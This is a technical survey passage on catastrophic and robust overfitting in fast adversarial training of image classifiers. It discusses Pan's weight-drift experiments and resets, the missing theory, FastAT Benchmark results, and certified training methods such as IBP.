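Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using the common settings of *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). Every 100 batches, the program saved the current weights w and their running average w̄, which it updated after each batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

Many training programs keep such an average because it often performs better than the latest weights. Before testing each saved network, Pan recomputed its batch-normalization statistics on training images. Without this step, the averaged network did no better than guessing.

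Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose by seven points. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed toward the input changes that fooled the network. Meanwhile, the averaged network kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

More frequent measurements gave some warning, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Images that the network had classified by the smallest margins lost their robustness first. The order in which images lost robustness had a rank correlation of 0.48 between two separately trained networks, so it depends partly on the images.

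Pan then tested networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

The experiment used 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The FGSM training loss varied by at most 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD accuracy, with a steep fall starting at α ≈ 0.6–0.8.

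If the training loss is this flat, its gradient does little to undo the change. This would also explain why PGD training is safer, since the PGD loss rises along the same line and its gradient pushes the weights back. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already described paths between ordinarily trained networks on which the loss stays low for clean images but rises under attack.

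However, 7.5% may be a larger change than it sounds. The benchmark uses label smoothing, which in its usual form gives the right class a target probability of 64% and the other nine 4% each. This keeps the loss from falling below 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured this loss, a 7.5% change from 1.9 would cover about a sixth of the range between these two values. A flat loss is also surprising when FGSM accuracy jumps during a collapse, unless the network also becomes less confident.

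The weights changed most in the later layers, which also contain most of the weights. Restoring the parts that had changed most raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%; it had been 40.9% before the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with a shortcut confined to the early layers, where Lin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had located it.

### Three propositions and a random walk

Pan calls a direction in weight space "blind" if moving along it barely changes the training loss but destroys robustness. Three propositions then describe the collapse:

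1. The average training step along a blind direction is close to zero, because the loss has almost no slope there. Random differences between batches can therefore carry the weights away, and training does not bring them back.
2. If this drift has no persistent bias, its expected squared size after T steps grows like σ²T for the current weights, where σ is the size of a typical random step. For the running average, it shrinks like σ²/T.
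3. Replacing the weights with their average therefore removes the drift and hardly changes the training loss.

Pan calls these propositions informal, and the second combines two different processes. In a random walk, each step starts where the last one ended, and the variance grows as σ²T. After 10,000 steps, the weights are typically 100σ from their starting point. A variance that shrinks as σ²/T is that of the average of T independent positions scattered around a fixed point. Those positions never drift, so they cannot explain the collapse.

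The average of a random walk lags behind the walk. With the averaging rule above, 600 batches of random walk move the weights about 24σ from the start but the average only about 4σ. After 100 epochs, or about 38,000 batches, the average has moved 96% as far as the weights. Averaging can therefore protect against recent drift but not against drift that built up long ago.

A flat direction also does not explain why the weights move along it. With millions of weights, a random walk could go in a huge number of directions, few of which should destroy robustness. Yet all three of Pan's runs collapsed within two epochs of one another, which suggests that something pushes the weights in a particular direction.

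Batch noise itself could push the weights systematically along a flat direction. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), noise moves the weights along a set of equally good solutions toward those where the gradient varies least between batches. It is unknown whether this happens in FGSM training, and the propositions do not predict how the collapse depends on the budget or the step size.

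### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the remedy replaces the weights with their average. It allows at most five of these resets, at least three epochs apart. The 8-point threshold lies between 6.5 points, the largest dip in 600 epochs of healthy training, and 9.6 points, the smallest first dip in a collapse.

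The reset works together with a new one-step training method, which trains on clean images and adds two penalties for differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets, but with resets all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

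However, only one of the four runs needed a reset. In one of the two earlier collapses, PGD accuracy on the held-out images had stayed high, so the check would have missed it. The later run with the same seed stayed robust without a reset, so resets cannot explain why it didn't collapse. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which seeds collapse, and that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the check never triggered a reset, so the good results come from the training method alone.

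The run that did need resets is better evidence that resets can rescue a run and that their timing is critical. Resetting it at epoch 18, without any check, also saved it and gave 49.99% accuracy. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the first reset by one epoch and lowered the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%.

### Why resets fail for plain FGSM

The measurements of drift come from plain FGSM training, where the average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Yet resets gave plain FGSM only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 37.28% that Pan and Yao had measured by keeping the best checkpoint. Without limits on the number and timing of resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the poor result to a persistent bias in plain FGSM that also shifts the average.

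The delay explains how the average could look safe at first. The measurements covered only about 600 batches after the collapse, when the new weights made up about 26% of the average. Robustness did not fall steeply until 60–80% of the way along the line to the collapsed weights. The new weights would take roughly 1,800 to 3,200 batches, or five to eight epochs, to reach that share. This estimate is rough because both ends of the line move during training.

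In longer records, the average often fails too. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and survived to the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing. Jia, Zhang and colleagues had reported the same failure with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023). The average's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 45.15% but ended at zero. It ended at 46.57% when they gave new weights less influence whenever the training attack became ineffective.

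A network can also be robust when tested and still collapse again as soon as training resumes. In the run where the reset came one epoch too late, that extra epoch made up only about 17% of the average. A reset moves the weights back but leaves the training rule unchanged, so any systematic push on the weights starts again.

If plain FGSM has such a push, the random-walk argument does not apply to the runs in which Pan measured the collapse. Pan restricts the argument to methods whose penalties suppress the bias, but the main evidence that the penalties do this is that the methods' averages stay robust. The measurements still show where the weights went and why the training loss did little to stop them. They don't establish what pushed the weights there, or whether the same movement causes the gradient concentration that Mehouachi and Jabari observed.

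## Why a full theory is still missing and what that costs

Deriving either catastrophic or robust overfitting from the training rule of a deep network requires overcoming several obstacles at once. Existing theories avoid some of them by simplifying the attack, the network or the training. Without a full theory, people choose remedies by trial and error, and a remedy that works in one setting can fail in another.

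### A training loss that jumps

In ordinary training, the images stay fixed, and gradient descent lowers a single continuous function of the weights. In adversarial training, the attacked images depend on the weights, so each update changes the data for the next one. If the attack always found the worst change to each image, training would still minimize a continuous function, the worst-case loss. But FGSM and PGD only approximate that change, and because they use the sign of the gradient, a small change in the weights can change the attacked image abruptly.

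Suppose a model has one weight θ, the attacker can choose any t between −1 and 1, and the loss is 3 + θt + 2t³. The slope at t = 0 is θ, so FGSM sets t to 1 if θ is positive and to −1 if θ is negative.

| θ | FGSM's choice | Loss under FGSM | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | t = 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| −0.1 | t = −1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

At θ = 0.1, gradient descent lowers θ. When θ crosses zero, the training loss falls by about 4, although the model is hardly more robust. Gradient descent then raises θ again, so θ keeps crossing zero, where the loss jumps. The standard proof that small gradient steps lower the loss requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply here. Gao and colleagues proved convergence for any attack, but only for extremely wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values.

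### An inner problem without an exact solution

In a deep network, the inner maximization is non-concave, so the loss can have many peaks inside the perturbation box, and no known fast method always finds the highest one. Theorists often assume an exact attack anyway, because Danskin's theorem then gives the gradient of the worst-case loss. But this assumption rules out catastrophic overfitting, since a network that resists an exact attack resists every attack within the same budget, so a theory of catastrophic overfitting has to model the errors of a particular attack.

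*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) gives a formula that helps with this. It considers an attack that takes m steps of size α along the gradient itself, without taking signs. If g is the gradient at the original image and H is the matrix of second derivatives there, step number t is

α(I + αH)^(t−1) g + higher-order terms

In a direction where the loss has curvature h, m gradient steps of size α add up to ((1 + αh)^m − 1)/h times the initial gradient in that direction. For ten steps of size 0.1, this factor is 1 if h = 0, about 11 if h = 5, and 0.2 if h = −5. A single step of size 1 gives a factor of 1 in all three cases. Several small steps therefore produce a large perturbation where the loss curves upward, while a single large step is unaffected by curvature. However, the formula describes an attack on a network with fixed weights, and it omits higher-order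 terms, which matter most when the loss is strongly curved.

### What the solvable models leave out

Linear predictors cannot show catastrophic overfitting, because FGSM is exact for them. Sabelli's exact equations for training cannot show it either, because an ℓ2 attack in the model they describe amounts to choosing one number between −1 and 1, and Sabelli solves this problem exactly at every step. The theorem also follows training only until two equally damaging attacks would first give different gradients. The model leaves out robust overfitting as well, because it uses a new example at every step.

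Very wide networks are not linear in their inputs, so a one-step attack such as FGSM can fail against them. But Fu and Wang's theory has no fixed budget and holds the input gradients at their starting values, which removes the changes that make FGSM fail. Their equations do not cover fixed-kernel training with a real FGSM step, which might still collapse.

A fixed kernel also leaves out feature learning. Li and colleagues found that the kernels of PGD-trained networks differ greatly from those of ordinary and FGSM-trained networks, so a model without feature learning cannot represent this difference. Li and Li analyze patch networks that learn features, but their proof restricts the attack to one patch.

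Other theorems cover untrained networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that a one-step attack succeeds against networks with random weights. This result does not explain how adversarial training can make networks resist such attacks, or why that resistance sometimes fails to extend to PGD.

### Curvature and weights together

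Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, curvature rose almost equally fast early in FGSM and PGD training, so this early rise does not show which run will fail.

A theory has to follow a loop. Curvature determines which image FGSM produces, that image determines the weight update, and the update changes the curvature. For a small training step of size τ, the curvature matrix H changes by about

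−τ Σₖ (∂H/∂θₖ) (∂L(θ, x + δ, y)/∂θₖ)

Here ∂H/∂θₖ measures how weight k affects the curvature, and the other factor measures how strongly training on the attacked image changes that weight. Both change during training. An equation for ∂H/∂θₖ needs further derivatives, which need their own equations, so the system never closes without some simplification. The four-filter network in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse may be small enough to analyze directly.

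The result would also depend on the attack. A derivation for FGSM, whose perturbations have a fixed length, would not necessarily explain the gradual collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw with one-step DeepFool.

Theory does not yet predict when robust overfitting begins, the point in training where robust test error stops falling and starts to rise. Upper bounds on the error cannot predict this point, because a bound can rise while the error keeps falling. Predicting it requires an equation for the error itself, or at least a lower bound on the error late in training that is higher than the error reached earlier.

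### The nearest thing to a derivation

Searches of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no theorem that derives catastrophic overfitting from a network's training dynamics, although they could have missed one stated in other terms. The closest results found were Pan's three informal propositions.

Pan also sketches why some directions in weight space should destroy robustness without changing the training loss much. A change to the last layer can increase the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, without changing any prediction on clean images. As the margin m grows, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks exponentially. With two classes, its size is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Training then does almost nothing to reverse the change, and attacks with few steps make little progress because the loss is so flat.

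Pan presents this as a sketch rather than a proof, and it fits the experiments poorly. Assuming those runs used the usual form of label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8. Larger margins raise the loss, so training would reduce them.

### Remedies without explanations

Researchers describe the gap in similar terms. Fu and Wang wrote in 2023 that most theory covered fully trained models and overlooked how robustness changes during training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) concludes that existing methods do not adequately explain the mechanism of catastrophic overfitting. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still found no systematic explanation and said that earlier work mostly addressed symptoms, such as too little variety in the attacks. All of these researchers had a reason to stress the gap because they were presenting a new theory or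 method, but the field does have many remedies and few derivations, which supports their description.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, show how a remedy can advance without an explanation. If z is the network's list of class scores and Δ is the change an attack makes to it, they prove that

L(z + Δ) ≤ L(z) + Δ·∇L(z) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

Training on the right-hand side of the inequality made several existing methods more robust. But the inequality limits the loss only for the perturbation that the attack found, not for a much worse one that FGSM may have missed. You and Lee attribute the improvement to a smoother loss surface, which they measured in the trained networks but did not derive from the training rule.

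### The FastAT benchmark

Without a theory, the main way to judge a remedy is to train a network with it. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, which compares 21 training methods, including two versions of PGD training. They reimplemented every method in a shared codebase and used each to train an 18-layer network for 100 epochs on each of three datasets, without extra data. Each result averages three random seeds. For every run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapsed late could still score respectably.

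The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, with standard deviations across seeds. ELLE and NuAT are one-step methods with penalties that keep the loss or the network's outputs smooth. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, is designed to keep label information out of the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
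| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

Some remedies work well in these settings. LIET came close to PGD training on all three datasets and took 37% as long on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also say that one-step methods can beat PGD training, but they mostly beat the version of PGD training without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10. The one-step methods all used averaging.

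ELLE is the clearest example of variation between seeds. It picks two random points in the perturbation box and a third on the line between them, then penalizes the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation. *SORA* describes ELLE as preventing catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and long training. But ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs at about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and one at about 3%. Under PGD-10, ELLE averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so with three runs, none can have scored below about 46.7%. The failed run therefore still scored well under PGD-10, the attack that Pan and Yao used to choose checkpoints. The strength of the penalty may also matter, since *SORA* warns that too large a coefficient can make the weights overflow.

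NuAT's results varied more between datasets. It was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. NuAT penalizes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, of the differences between the network's outputs across a batch. Pan's method includes a similar penalty, and the best penalty weight also depended on the dataset. A penalty weight of 4 worked on CIFAR-10 but gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100, where 1.25 gave 27.15%. Pan found these values by trying several, because the weight-drift account does not predict them.

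Three seeds are also too few to show that a method is safe. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, three runs will all finish without a collapse 73% of the time. Seeing at least one collapse with 95% probability would take 29 runs.

### Larger budgets and certified training

De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before the attack, was stable at a perturbation budget of 16/255. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested it at the same budget on a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 7.13% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.43 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. At 24/255, the average was 0.23%.

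De Palma and colleagues tried to prevent these collapses with certified training, which aims to produce networks with provable robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range for each unit that covers all permitted inputs, rather than searching for a bad perturbation. The final ranges give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss along FGSM's direction is 4t(1 − t). FGSM evaluates it only at t = 1, where it is 0, and misses the peak of 1 at t = 1/2. Any valid upper bound is at least 1, so training on the bound penalizes such peaks.

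The bound can be very loose. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP treats the units as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow with depth, so De Palma and colleagues combined the IBP loss with the loss under attack in two ways:

- MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP
- Exp-IBP: L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

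If L_attack is 2, L_IBP is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about a billion, while Exp-IBP gives about 19. This difference matters in deep networks, where the IBP loss can start out enormous. ForwAbs, which needs less computation, penalizes a rough estimate of the width of the ranges.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in the 160-epoch experiments. Exp-IBP used N-FGSM as its attack.

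| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

At the two larger budgets on CIFAR-10, IBP alone had the highest average. It uses no attack in training, so it cannot overfit to one. At 8/255, where attacks still work well, its result was weak because its bound is loose.

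These remedies also needed tuning. On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, all three combined methods prevented collapse at 20/255 and 24/255, and at 24/255 they were more robust and faster than five-step PGD training. But De Palma and colleagues had chosen the coefficients for 24/255, and with the same coefficients the methods lost a lot of robustness at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, ELLE did much better than certified training at every budget, despite its unstable results in the FastAT Benchmark. On SVHN at 12/255, N-FGSM was stable by itself, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse.

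### What nobody can predict before a run

Researchers know many of the conditions that make catastrophic overfitting more likely. Wong and colleagues listed the starting point, step size, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* adds training images with large gradients. These factors help rank settings by risk, but they do not give the budget or step size at which a particular network will collapse. In shorter runs by De Palma and colleagues, N-FGSM at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 collapsed in a seven-layer network but not in a similar five-layer one, and no theory predicts that difference. Researchers also cannot calculate which seeds will fail or how strong a penalty a new dataset needs.

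Robust overfitting is more regular than catastrophic overfitting, but the point where it starts is just as hard to calculate in advance. For both failures, people have to attack held-out images during training and keep the best checkpoint. The failed ELLE run shows that even a ten-step attack can be too weak for this check.
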